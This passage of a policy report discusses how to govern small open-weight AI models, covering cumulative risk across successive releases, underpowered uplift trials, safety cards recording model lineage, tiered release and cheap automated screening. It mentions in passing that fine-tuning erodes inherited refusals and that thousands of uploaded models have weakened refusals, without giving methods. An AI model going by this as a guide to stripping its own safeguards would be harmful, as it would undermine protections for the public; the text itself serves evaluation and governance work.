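The argument for looking only at added risk is fairly strong. If an equally capable model is already free to download, holding back another one protects nobody and deprives honest users of whatever the new model does better. The problem is that small increases can add up over successive releases, because each new model can become the baseline for the next. This could happen under a hypothetical rule that lets a release raise a beginner's chance of completing a dangerous task by at most 3 percentage points over the best model already available.

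| | Chance of success with the best available model | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4% | – | – |
| First release | 6% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Fifth release | 14% | 2 points | 10 points |
| Tenth release | 24% | 2 points | 20 points |

Every release passes, so no developer breaks the rule, but if 100 people tried the task each year, the expected number of successes would still rise from 4 to 24.

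Each individual step would also be too small to detect reliably. A trial would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 6%, but the largest public laboratory trial had 153 people in total. Testing each release separately would therefore almost certainly find "no significant increase" every time, even if the total increase across releases were large.

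One remedy is to keep comparing each new model with those already available when deciding whether to release it, and to track total risk separately against a fixed starting point, such as the models available in January 2025. If the total passes an agreed level, governments would know to strengthen defences even if blocking the next release would achieve little. A fixed limit on releases would be stricter, but it would work only if developers in every major country kept to it.

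The risk a small model adds to what is "already available" also depends on the hardware that existing models need. A 3-billion-parameter model on a laptop may get the same score as a 671-billion-parameter model on a rented server. The small model then adds no new ability, but it still adds some risk because the company that owns the server can cut off users of the larger model. Wallace's team compared gpt-oss with much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. A fair test of gpt-oss-20b would also compare it with the best models that already ran on the same graphics card.

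### Safety records that follow a model

Testers could more easily choose which models to examine if each one came with a record of its origins. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, a page describing the model, and about three quarters of the cards included some safety information. Only 21% came with an acceptable-use policy. Popular models were no better documented than the rest.

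The survey mostly counted safety-related words, so it probably overstates how many developers had tested anything. Many model cards only warned that the model might produce harmful content, without describing a test that others could repeat. They also rarely disclosed in a consistent way which other models had supplied training data.

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card to fill these gaps. It would record which models a new model was built from or learned from, where its safety training came from, and how it behaved in specific tests. The card would be especially useful for reasoning models, because fine-tuning can erode the refusals that a model inherits. A developer who copies the safety claims from the original model's card may be describing behaviour that the new model no longer shows.

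Limite shows how complicated such a record can get. Besides VibeThinker-3B and two Qwen3 models, Prignano and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as teachers for the later fine-tuning. Paradigma could list all of these on a card, but it could not complete Limite's record because Weibo didn't name the stronger models that taught VibeThinker. A rule on safety cards would need to cover teachers as well as the model being released.

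Safety cards would mainly help testers, who could examine a widely copied model closely and then check a sample of the models derived from it. Criminals won't fill in the cards honestly, and someone who uploads a model with its refusals removed may not fill one in at all.

### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues want developers to base how openly they release a model on how safe they can show it to be, with wider access for models whose risks they can control. They point out that some of the ten most-downloaded open-weight text models were about 400 times larger than others, and argue that models this different shouldn't all get the same assessment. They treat size as an imperfect sign of risk, and the evidence on small reasoning models shows that it is even less reliable, at least for skills such as programming, where a computer can check the results. Tiers based on measured hacking or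 biology skills would be more reliable than tiers based on size.

A developer could first offer a model only as a hosted service, then give the weights to selected testers, and publish them if nothing alarming turned up. The delay would let the developer see some of the ways people misuse the model and respond before the weights are public. It would also give outside testers time to prepare. Kimi K3's developer announced in advance that it would publish the weights at the end of July 2026, and AISI planned a test for when they came out.

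The last tier can't be undone, however, and a single leak from an earlier tier has the same effect. Developers also don't share a standard. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Tiered release may therefore do more to slow the spread of a new ability than to stop it, but a delay of several months could give people valuable time to repair software.

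### Frontier results as early warning

Small models tend to reach the abilities of frontier models later, so tests of frontier models can show what small models may be able to do in the future. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models before others have similar abilities without safeguards. The gap in general ability is probably a year or somewhat more for models that run on one graphics card.

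An institute could note the date when a frontier model first completes a dangerous task, then give the same task to the best card-sized models every few months. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, broke into AISI's hardest network. If card-sized models trail frontier models by 10 to 13 months at hacking, one of them might do the same between about September and December 2027. These dates are a planning assumption and are very uncertain.

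The warning could also be wrong for particular skills. Small models may take much longer to match the frontier on tasks that need obscure knowledge, or may never do so without documents to consult. They could match it sooner than expected where a developer trains a model for one skill, as Paradigma did for mathematics. Regular tests on the same tasks would reveal both kinds of error, provided the institute keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train on them.

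### The cost of testing and who should pay

There are too many small models to test them all thoroughly. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If each of them tested one model a week and did nothing else, the unit would take about three and a half years to test the 6,500 models on Hugging Face labelled as having weakened refusals. Most of these are close copies of a few originals, though, so testing the originals would cover much of the risk.

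The main expenses in a safety evaluation are the specialists who build the tasks and read the results and, above all, trials with people, which can take months. Computation costs much less. Running AISI's 70 narrow tasks five times each, with every attempt reaching its limit, would use 875 million tokens, which would cost less than $100 at the $0.11 per million that Fort paid for gpt-oss-20b.

This suggests screening many models cheaply and automatically, using a good harness and with refusals removed. Only models that match a frontier system whose results caused concern would go on to further training, expert review and perhaps a human trial. The EU may not need a new law to use such a screen as a regulatory trigger, because Article 51 already allows the Commission to supplement its computation threshold with benchmarks.

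Small developers can reasonably object to paying these costs themselves. The final training run of a model like Limite costs a few thousand dollars, so a compulsory human trial could cost many times more than the model. Some university groups would stop publishing, and less scrupulous developers would publish anonymously. Legislators have taken this concern seriously. The heaviest duties in SB 53 apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and New York adopted the same test, as Cooley reports. The European Commission also revised its lower threshold after deciding that research models from universities and non-profits were a poor guide to what the law should cover.

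A developer's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is, since a small company can publish a capable model as easily as a large one. But when a model's weights are open, a public institute can download it and test it without the developer's money or permission. The developer could then be required only to keep an honest record of where the model came from and how it did on a short standard test.
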